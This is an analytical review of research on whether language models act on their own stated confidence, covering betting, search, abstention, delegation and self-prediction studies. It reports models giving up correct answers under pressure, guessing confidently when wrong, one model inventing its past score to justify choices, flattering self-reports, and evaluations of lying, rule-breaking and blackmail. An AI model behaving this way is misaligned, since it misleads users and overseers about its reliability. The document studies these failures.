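Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models using a collection of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes by AI systems, and found that the more self-consistent models reproduced more of them. With so few models, this doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. But a model that has learned a wrong dose can be both consistent and wrong, because it will write that dose into its advice and then approve it on review.

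### Betting against one's own forecast

The comparisons so far have been between statements and other statements, like LaPiere's early comparison of opinions with hotel policies. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence with what the models did when they had to bet, decide whether to search, or respond to a user who disagreed. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small.

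The experiments measured confidence in three ways, though not every experiment used all three. The verbal measure, the only self-report, is a probability that the model writes out. The logit measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to replying "T" and "F" when asked whether something is true. The sampling measure is the share of 100 repeated answers that match the model's main answer.

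The betting experiment began with a warm-up. A model had $100 and a market that priced heads at 0.25, although the coin was fair. If it wants to maximize its expected money, it should put all $100 on heads. The researchers also tried logarithmic utility, which penalizes heavy losses. There the best share of the money to bet is

(p − m) / (1 − m)

where p is the model's probability and m is the market price. Here that is 0.25 / 0.75, or $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount in all four versions of the task, and all the models except Gemma always chose the right side. Bet sizes under logarithmic utility deserve less weight, because one of the prompt's worked examples is wrong. It recommends $13.30 on "No" where the correct bet is $40. That error doesn't affect which side is right.

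The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, all opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers first measured the model's confidence, then showed it the market price in a separate prompt and asked for a bet. With the price at 0.454, a model that had given "Yes" a 70% probability should bet on "Yes", and the bet should be $45 under logarithmic utility.

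No model bet on the side favored by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, whichever utility and measure of confidence the researchers used. Chance would give 50%, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence more often than not. Each model chose much the same sides under both kinds of utility, so its bets were stable rather than random, but its earlier forecast did not predict them well.

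### Does the market price explain the bets?

One objection is that only the betting prompt shows the model the price, which lowers the correspondence between its bets and its stated confidence. The price reflects the judgment of many forecasters, so a model might reasonably revise its forecast after seeing it.

Suppose the model moves part of the way toward the price. If w is the weight it keeps on its own forecast, its new probability is

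p′ = wp + (1 − w)m

The side of the bet then depends on the sign of p′ − m = w(p − m), which is the same as the sign of p − m as long as w is above zero. A model that forecast 70%, was given a price of 0.454 and weighted the two equally would arrive at 57.7%. Its best bet under logarithmic utility would fall from $45 to about $23 but stay on "Yes". Moving toward the price therefore explains smaller bets but not bets on the opposite side.

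Some opposite bets could have innocent causes. A model that trusts the price completely has no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt required it to bet. The prompt also told the model to form its own estimate, so it may have produced a new one. If it said 47% the first time and 44% the second, a price of 0.454 would lie between them and the bet would switch sides. Such a case counts the same as any other in the 79% figure. These causes can't explain every opposite bet, because Pal and colleagues report that models often bet against predictions they had made with high confidence.

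Another weakness of the published Metaculus prompt is that its only worked example shows a model that should bet on "Yes", which could push models toward "Yes" on every question. Replacing it with an example that ends in "No" would test this. Asking the model for a probability after it has seen the price, just before it bets, would show whether it revised its forecast or ignored it when betting.

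Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid the problem of the price because their odds are simply the terms of a bet, not other people's opinion. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for probabilities and decisions in 16 separate prompts. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words:

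- act if the probability is above 33.3%;
- act, given that a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm;
- take a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't.

The bet's expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third, so all three call for the same decision.

GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this. Its decisions changed near the threshold in the instructions, and the wording made little difference. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under the other wordings. This resembles Campbell's account of the hotel owners, in which the acts express one attitude but one of them has a higher threshold. The weaker models' decisions still tracked their probabilities, but didn't change at the threshold the instructions set.

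In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% as much power to predict decisions as all the model's other answers combined. This is good evidence that stated confidence guides simple decisions in recent models. It doesn't show that those models would pass the Metaculus test, where they would see a price and choose how much to bet. All seven models in Pal and colleagues' study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Their age could explain part of the difference, and the format of the bets could explain another part.

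### A reliable search tool

In their second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked 400 trivia questions and measured the model's confidence in each answer. They then repeated each question in a new conversation and offered the model a search tool. They told the model that the tool would give reliably correct answers, and to use it only when unsure.

Nobody can say exactly how much doubt counts as "unsure", so the researchers didn't set a threshold. They sorted the questions by confidence into ten groups and calculated how often the model answered without searching in each one. They then scored the match between the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

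ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is 10 and d is the difference between a group's rank for confidence and its rank for answering without the tool. The score is +1 if the model searches less at every step up in confidence, and −1 if it searches more at every step. Swapping two neighboring groups in an otherwise perfect order gives 0.988.

Most scores were positive but well below 1. Scores were close to zero for Llama with the logit measure and for Mistral with the verbal one. Some models answered without searching even when their confidence was near zero.

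The score depends only on the order of the groups' search rates. A model that searched on 2% of the questions it was least confident about, and slightly less often with each increase in confidence, would score +1 although it hardly ever searched. Also, with only 40 questions per group, the measured rate for a group with a true search rate of 50% will often be off by eight percentage points, which can change the order when the real differences are modest. So a score near zero could mean that confidence has no influence on searching, or only a weak one.

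### A user who says the answer is wrong

In the third experiment, the researchers challenged each answer with a statement such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model kept its answer. The questions covered computer code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. As before, a score of +1 means the model kept its answer more often at every step up in confidence.

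Like a market price, a user's challenge is new information, since users are sometimes right. But the challenge didn't depend on the question, so a model has no obvious reason to take it more seriously when its own confidence is high. It should still keep its highest-confidence answers most often.

| Model | Score with logit confidence | Score with sampling confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not measured |
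| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not measured |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not measured |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Llama's score depends heavily on the measure of confidence. On the factual questions, it was −0.89 with the logit measure, which suggests that Llama gave up its surest answers most readily, and +0.64 with sampling, which suggests nearly the opposite.

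Pal and colleagues offer two general explanations for their results. The measures may not capture whatever drives the model's behavior, or the model may have no stable confidence to measure. Llama's scores fit the first explanation better, because sampling showed an orderly relation that the logit measure did not. The researchers also found that asking the three open models to write a confidence number at the end of their first answer raised the sampling-based scores by 0.19 on average. The written number may have guided the later reply, much as Koriat and Goldsmith's participants may have tried to act consistently with ratings they remembered.

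Later studies find the same problem in newer models. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Confidence was still a good predictor of which right answers it would give up. Giving way isn't always a mistake, either. If a model is right with probability a, abandons right answers at rate k and corrects wrong ones at rate c, a challenge changes its accuracy by

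(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below c / (c + k). A model that is usually wrong can gain from reconsidering even if it also gives up many of its right answers.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on spatial and physical reasoning and compared their stated confidence before and after a challenge. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Luna had an adjusted rate of giving in of 61.3 percentage points, yet its average stated confidence rose by 0.033. The confidence stated after the challenge refers to the new answer, so a model that switched because of good evidence could reasonably be just as confident as before. But here, repeating the same assertion three times could be enough to make a model abandon a correct answer. The stated confidence alone would not show a user that this had happened.

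### Calibration is a separate question

Pal and colleagues found only a weak average correlation between how well calibrated a model's confidence is and how consistently the model acts on it. They ranked their models on both measures in eight comparisons, and the correlations averaged 0.17, ranging from −0.46 to 0.69. Consistency correlated more strongly with performance on the task, with an average of 0.51.

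These figures are very uncertain because each comparison involved at most seven models. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the correlations with calibration was that high, so the results don't rule out a moderate link.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated without acting consistently with its forecasts, and vice versa. A model that claims 90% confidence in everything and always bets accordingly is consistent, even if it is right only 60% of the time. Another model could make perfectly calibrated forecasts and place its bets at random.

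Profit is a poor test of whether forecasts agree with each other or whether actions follow them. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that good probability forecasts in recent benchmarks often fail to produce profitable trades. But a trader who follows a good forecast will still make nothing if the market's forecast is equally good.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a way to compare a model's forecasts with its actions without assuming what the model is trying to achieve. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability but diagnoses only the first group, and that group turns out to be ill more often. The model's decisions then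 contain information that its stated probability left out.

This happened with every model on all four medical tasks, but to different degrees. Adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. So a model's action can reflect more knowledge than its report, the opposite of the mismatch in the missing file example. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. The models whose decisions best matched their forecasts did not necessarily have the most coherent forecasts.

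### Walking into a wall

A bet or a challenge always gives a model something new to consider, but the task in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. The prompt showed the whole maze at every step.

The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to read its position and whether it had the key and had opened the door. They also used its moves to estimate how much it valued each situation. Their "belief-action gap" is the value the model loses by not choosing the best move, given what the probes read. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes read the position less accurately after the reasoning, so better knowledge of its position doesn't seem to explain the smaller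 gap.

The estimated values are a weak point. Without reasoning, they predicted only 29% of the model's moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. This rose to 45% with reasoning. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model was trying to do, and some of the improvement with reasoning may come from a better estimate.

Three of the model's failures don't depend on that estimate. In each, the model walked into a wall, but when the researchers asked separately about the same situation, it correctly answered that the direction was blocked. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens. The separate question also drew attention to the wall, while moving required planning a whole route. The model had the information both times but may have used it only when asked.

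## Answering when a wrong answer is costly

Walking into a wall never helps in a maze, but answering a question right after saying "I'm not sure" can be sensible. It depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. A model whose probability of being right is c can expect to score

c − λ(1 − c) = (1 + λ)c − λ

by answering. This is zero when c = λ/(1 + λ), which is therefore the decision threshold. Answering pays if c is above it, and abstaining is better if c is below it.

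| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Decision threshold | Expected score if 67% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.67 |
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.64 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.34 |
| 2 | 67% | +0.01 |
| 10 | 91% | −2.63 |
| 100 | 99% | −32.33 |

When a wrong answer loses 0.1 points, even a model that is only 30% sure gains 0.23 points on average by answering. Someone at a pub quiz can reasonably say "I'm not sure, maybe Lisbon?" because a wrong guess loses the team nothing, but it would be unreasonable for a nurse to give a drug when equally unsure of the dose.

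Abstaining can also carry a penalty, perhaps because the user has to look the answer up elsewhere. If that penalty is a points, the threshold for answering falls to (λ − a)/(1 + λ). With λ = 10 and a = 1, that is 82% instead of 91%. Saying "I'm not sure" when giving an answer can also lower the penalty for a wrong one, because the user can check it before relying on it. An observer therefore has to know the stakes before calling a doubtful answer a mismatch.

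### Ten models under rising penalties

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models explicitly how they would be scored, including a penalty for wrong answers that ranged from 0.1 to 100. In this test, called RiskEval, the models could answer each question or reply "ABSTAIN", and they gave their confidence along with their answers. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

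As the penalty for a wrong answer rose, the models kept answering almost every question, though their decisions about whether to answer should have changed. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which was appropriate because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues measured this with policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model followed the threshold rule, given its stated confidence. Policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5 and dropped abruptly at 10 and above. The high values are not very impressive, because a model that usually states 67% confidence and answers every question follows the rule most of the time when the threshold is 50%.

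The high-stakes results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini are averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Normalized utility is the average score divided by 1 + λ, which keeps it between −1 and 1. For the last column, the researchers overrode the model's decisions and applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence.

| Benchmark | Average confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Normalized utility, own decisions | Normalized utility, rule enforced |
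|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.670 | 0.580 | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.859 | 0.089 | 0.160 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K | 0.981 | 0.023 | 0.711 | 0.003 | 0.022 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini followed the rule on only about a quarter of the questions. At a penalty of 10, a normalized utility of −0.537 is a loss of 5.9 points per question, and −0.087 is a loss of about 1 point.

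Enforcing the rule therefore helped a great deal, but abstaining on every question would have scored higher still, at 0. The rule can only work as well as the confidence it uses, which was badly calibrated here, differing from accuracy by an average of 58 percentage points. All ten models still lost points on this exam with the rule enforced. Most of GPT-5-mini's improvement must have come from answering fewer questions rather than from picking out the ones it could answer.

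Poor calibration doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini broke the rule, though, because its confidence was fairly accurate on GPQA Diamond, where it followed the rule even less often. Being 86% sure is respectable for graduate-level science, but it isn't enough to justify answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one. On GSM8K, the model was nearly certain and nearly always right, so the rule usually required it to answer.

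As with bets, a model can have high policy consistency while acting on confidence that is far too high. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency on Humanity's Last Exam, at 0.619, but its calibration error of 0.726 was worse than GPT-5-mini's, and it lost more points. The measure is also strict at high confidence levels. At a penalty of 100, the threshold for answering is 99%, so a model that reports 95% confidence breaks the rule if it answers, even though its "95%" may not be that precise.

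"Almost everything" also needs a qualification for GPT-5-mini, which probably declined some questions, but far too few. If a model answers every question, its normalized utility is its accuracy minus the threshold. With thresholds of at least 0.91, GPT-5-mini could only have scored −0.537 that way with an accuracy of 37% or more, and the calibration figures suggest that it was right much less often than that.

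The wording of the prompt may have encouraged the models to answer. After stating the scoring rule, it told the model to "provide your best answer in your own words". A second version added that the model should use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and should reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the second version kept the request for a best answer, and neither version stated the confidence threshold, so each model had to work it out. Adding "answer only if you are more than 91% sure" would show whether models fail to work out the threshold or fail to act on it.

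### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They found that models' decisions were approximately rational, given the models' own estimates of their chances of success.

In their experiment, each model acted as a contractor and received nine offers of Python programming work in sequence. Before each new offer, it saw the results of its earlier contracts. It then stated its likelihood of success and accepted or declined the offer before writing any code. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so a model would break even on average at a 50% chance of success. The researchers drew the jobs from 271 tasks that all the models tested at the time had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, in equal proportions on average. Accepting every offer would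 therefore earn nothing in the long run, as would declining every offer.

Every model was overconfident. Even after repeated failures, the models' average predicted success stayed above 50%. But some became much more selective about which jobs they accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence had fallen only a little, and it was no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly no profit.

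To test for rationality, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far and fitted the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions, so a model's stated likelihood of success was a good guide to whether it would accept a contract.

This is a weaker standard than the one in RiskEval, because the threshold can be anywhere. A model that accepts only jobs it is at least 70% sure of passes up many bets that it expects to be profitable. Barkan and colleagues treat this as aversion to risk. If the value of winning a dollar is 1 and the value of having won nothing is 0, then a model that is indifferent at 70% must value losing a dollar at u, where

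0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u = 0

This makes u about −2.33, so the loss counts for more than twice as much as the gain. Such caution is rational in economic theory.

The researchers also calculated how much each model valued each level of profit, and found that the value always rose with profit, as rationality requires. But their method guarantees this result. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars and p is the fitted threshold at that level, their equation can be rearranged as

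u(w) − u(w − 1) = [p / (1 − p)] × [u(w + 1) − u(w)]

Since p/(1 − p) is positive for any threshold between 0% and 100%, if any extra dollar adds value, every extra dollar must. Only the finding that decisions followed a threshold could have turned out differently. A model that accepts nearly everything can easily meet even that condition, because a threshold below all of its confidence estimates will fit.

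### How far the two results conflict

| | RiskEval | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| When the model states its confidence | Along with its answer | Before attempting the task |
| Cost of a mistake, relative to the gain | 0.1 to 100 times | Always equal |
| What counts as a good decision | Following the break-even threshold | Following some threshold of the model's own |
| Feedback on earlier attempts | No | Yes |
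| Models | Ten, from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Llama, GPT and Claude models |

Much of the conflict comes from the two definitions of a good decision. A model's confidence can predict its decisions even when its threshold is wrong. A model that answers nearly every RiskEval question would still look rational by Barkan and colleagues' method, since a very low threshold fits its choices. Because they never changed the $1 penalty, their results can't show whether a model would raise its threshold if the penalty rose, which is what RiskEval tests.

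But some of the conflict remains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned down about half the jobs when a mistake cost only $1, whereas the RiskEval models rarely abstained even when the penalty for a wrong answer was ten times the reward for a right one. The difference may lie in the models. Wang and colleagues tested none from Anthropic, and the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits most in the contract game. The contract prompt also encouraged refusals more, by telling the model to decline any job it wasn't confident about and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

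A model may also be more confident in an answer after writing it than it would be from the question alone. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models estimate the chances of success on 100 hard programming tasks, either from the task description and existing code or after seeing a finished solution by the same model. For one task, involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimate was 45% before seeing the solution and 82% after, although the solution did not work. A model following the rules of the contract game would have declined at the first estimate and accepted at the second.

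Across all 100 tasks, the estimates all three models made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward, but the differences could be due to chance. The models were overconfident both times. After seeing the finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average, although it had succeeded on 35% of the tasks.

Timing can't be the whole explanation for RiskEval, because the models often stated a confidence below the threshold even when they gave it together with an answer. A direct test would be to run the contract game with penalties of $1, $3 and $10, and ask for the likelihood of success in a separate conversation. A risk-neutral model should raise its threshold from 50% to 75% to 91%. If the threshold hardly moved, the conclusion from RiskEval would hold even for models whose confidence predicts their choices.

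### Handing the question to a teammate

In both experiments, a model wrote its confidence in the same reply as its decision, so either could have influenced the other. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this by not asking for confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is to maximize the team's right answers. Beforehand, it sees 50 other questions and which of them the teammate got right. The threshold for answering is the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is higher than 40%.

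Ackerman compared these choices with how the models had done on the same questions in an earlier test. Some questions look hard to anyone, so he controlled for features such as topic and length. For many models, getting a question right in the earlier test was still correlated with choosing to answer it in the game, but only weakly, at most 0.3. When he replaced correctness with the uncertainty in the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

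Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly, and OpenAI's models in particular tended to answer too many questions themselves. Grok 3 delegated too much. In one game, it handed over a question about the video game Terraria to a teammate that had got 5 of 50 questions right. Grok 3 had previously answered that question with an average probability of 74%, and it gave the same date again while delegating.

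When the prompt allowed explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 gave unreliable ones. The game had not told it its own score, but it claimed to have got 11 of the 50 earlier questions right in one reply and 32 in another, and the invented score tended to support whatever it then did. In a further reply, it said that it had no confident knowledge about another Terraria question but would answer anyway, because it and its teammate were equally accurate overall. It should have considered its chance of getting that particular question right, and handed the question to its teammate if it was less sure than usual.

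Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. These self-reports mostly matched the models' measured uncertainty less well than their choices in the game did, and depended more on whether a question looked hard. So when a model says it is unsure and then answers, its decision to answer may be a better guide to its uncertainty than its statement. This agrees with Yamin and colleagues' findings on medical diagnoses.

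The game has its own weakness, since models may have learned from training which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. Ackerman also tried a version with no teammate, where a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and passing left the score unchanged. The results were broadly similar, but the models relied more on how hard a question would be for people in general.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

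Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models answer when they should abstain because of the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises a model's expected score.

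When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Scoring that gives a point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones can favor guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and would guess right on 10% of the rest. It scores 600 if it admits ignorance on the rest and 640 if it guesses, so guessing makes it look better even though it adds 360 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would lower its score to 280. The numbers are invented, but without a penalty, guessing raises the score whenever some guesses are right.

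Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". Wang and colleagues used two of those nine, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, with penalties meant to discourage the constant answering that both tests normally reward.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions to each benchmark, with a matching penalty of

λ = t / (1 − t)

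This is the threshold formula solved for the penalty. A target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3 (the paper mistakenly gives 2), and 90% to a penalty of 9. One could then check whether a model abstains more as the target rises, without asking how confident it is.

The incentive explanation fits RiskEval well. Training and selecting models on tests that never penalize guessing does little to teach them to require more confidence before answering when the penalty for a mistake is larger. But Kalai and colleagues argue from the scoring rules and do not compare models trained with and without penalties. OpenAI provides more direct evidence that rewards matter. It rewarded GPT-5 for admitting when it could not complete a task, and GPT-5 made up answers about missing charts less often than the older o3, though many other things changed between the two models.

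RiskEval also gives a reason to doubt that rewriting the instructions alone would change much, because the models it tested were already told the penalty and mostly didn't adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues want major benchmarks to adopt penalties so that developers have a reason to train for them, which would be a bigger change than adding a sentence to a prompt.

### How often current models guess

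*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, already penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its main score gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Models are told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than answering wrongly, but they aren't told the size of the penalty.

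The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort was right on 39% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong, for a net score of about −10. Claude Opus 4.1 was right on 36%, but it abstained more and had a net score of 4.8, the highest of the 36 models tested and one of only three scores above zero.

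Models have since learned much more, but many still guess often. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (late October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's rate is also 4% at medium effort, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm's results page for the current version.

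So frequent guessing isn't inevitable in a leading model. Incentives also can't fully explain these differences, because all three companies compete on much the same benchmarks. Their training must differ in some way that affects how often their models guess.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model more useful. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the best net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Those two figures imply that it gets about 12% of all the questions wrong, which would be a hallucination rate of more than half. It still has the best score because there are so few questions it can't answer.

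AA-Omniscience doesn't collect confidence ratings from models, so none of these rates measures a mismatch between report and action. A model could use the threshold perfectly and still have a hallucination rate of 100%. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers. With a threshold of 50%, it should answer all of them. It would get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of 20, and its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never abstained. To find out how many wrong answers GPT-6.2 Astra gave despite being less than 50% confident, a tester would have to ask for its confidence on the same questions in separate conversations.

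## Whether a model's report about itself is about that model

A model's statement about its confidence or knowledge tells us about that model only if the statement depends on the model's own state. A stock phrase that AI assistants in general produce, such as "I don't have that information", can have the same wording as a statement that does. To tell the two apart, researchers look for ways models differ and check whether each model's statements about itself fit that model better than they fit the others.

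### Predicting one's own behavior

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, does this with nine behavioral evaluations. Eight measure how often models:

- give up a correct answer when a user disputes it;
- choose an answer they believe is wrong because it earns more points;
- lie under pressure;
- treat applicants differently by age, sex or race;
- misuse dangerous tools;
- break an airline's rules for a pushy customer;
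- hand that customer over to a human;
- resort to blackmail or similar harm when their goals are threatened.

The ninth measures accuracy on exam questions. The study has twelve model entries because it tests six small and mid-size models once each, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning.

Every evaluation has several conditions. In the test with the disputing user, the conditions are exam subjects, and the measured rate is the share of correct answers in a subject that the model gives up. In a separate prompt, the researchers ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in such situations. They then correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones. Correlation measures whether the predictions follow the pattern of the true rates, whether or not they match their level, so predictions of 1%, 2% and 4% for true rates of 10%,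 20% and 40% score a perfect 1. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the disputing-user test by predicting 0% for every subject.

Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are imprecise. With 20 questions in a subject and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, called the noise ceiling, for each combination of model and evaluation. They dropped combinations where the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the behavior never varied, which left 93 of the 108.

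| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Same description, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
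| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

Direct self-report was almost useless. Showing the model the exact items helped, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same items worked just as well. The difference between the two results, +0.24 and +0.28, is within the margin of error.

The +0.35 figure is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging many models' answers cancels out some of their individual mistakes. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behavior. Answers correlated +0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and +0.25 with the behavior of other models. If the answers came from self-knowledge, the first figure should be clearly higher than the second.

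### What each control removes

The +0.24 would have looked like modest self-knowledge without the control question about AI agents in general. That control shows that a model can do equally well from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Other controls rule out explanations for why the self-reports were so weak.

One such explanation is that the models pictured different situations from those in the test. Showing them the exact items rules this out, at least for the five evaluations without long interactions. In the other four, the models saw only the opening and had to predict the rest. Random variation in the answers isn't the explanation either, because two halves of a model's repeated predictions correlated at 0.8 to 0.95.

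Models might also behave so much alike that there is nothing individual to report. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model:

share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. This model-specific share was about 4% for exam accuracy, since the same subjects are hard for different models, but about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Self-reports about the airline therefore had a lot of model-specific variation to predict, but their correlation with behavior was +0.01.

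The models could also have been hiding what they knew. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. The model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, and only some lists include the sensitive one. Comparing the totals gives a rate for the sensitive behavior without the model reporting it directly. Among the six smaller models, rates obtained this way had zero correlation with behavior. This makes concealment less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model could work out the purpose of the lists.

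The general question still described the situation in the second person, so the model may have imagined itself in it and answered about itself. When Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person, asking about the model itself still gave no advantage. They also had models read records of past behavior. On average, models predicted their own remaining behavior from their own record no better than they predicted another model's from that model's record (+0.24 against +0.25).

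The answers show some sign of self-related information, but not in a form that helps an observer. When models predicted how named models would do on particular exam questions, their predictions fitted their own performance (+0.28) better than that of the model they were asked about (+0.21). Models seem to attempt a question when they read it, and this affects their prediction regardless of which model it is about.

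### A flattering difference

Asking about "you" did change how high the predictions were. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' predictions about themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions about AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when given the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, predictions from a description were 7 points higher for "you". Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

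Part of the difference may be that "Would you do this?" tends to produce a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about other agents tends to produce an estimate. A statement of policy can be sincere but still predict the model's behavior poorly. In one comparison among the smaller models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general.

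Asking models about AI agents in general removed much of the bias, but the typical error was slightly larger than when they were asked about themselves (27 points compared with 25). For choosing wrong answers that score higher, models' predictions were on average only 2 points too low for themselves but 31 points too high for AI agents in general.

The larger models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', though the margin of error does not rule out a modest improvement.

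### Training on the model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models how they behave by training them on records of their own conduct. They measured each model's tendency to say yes, meaning how much more often it endorsed a behavior when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". All four became better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it. The average shift was 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma.

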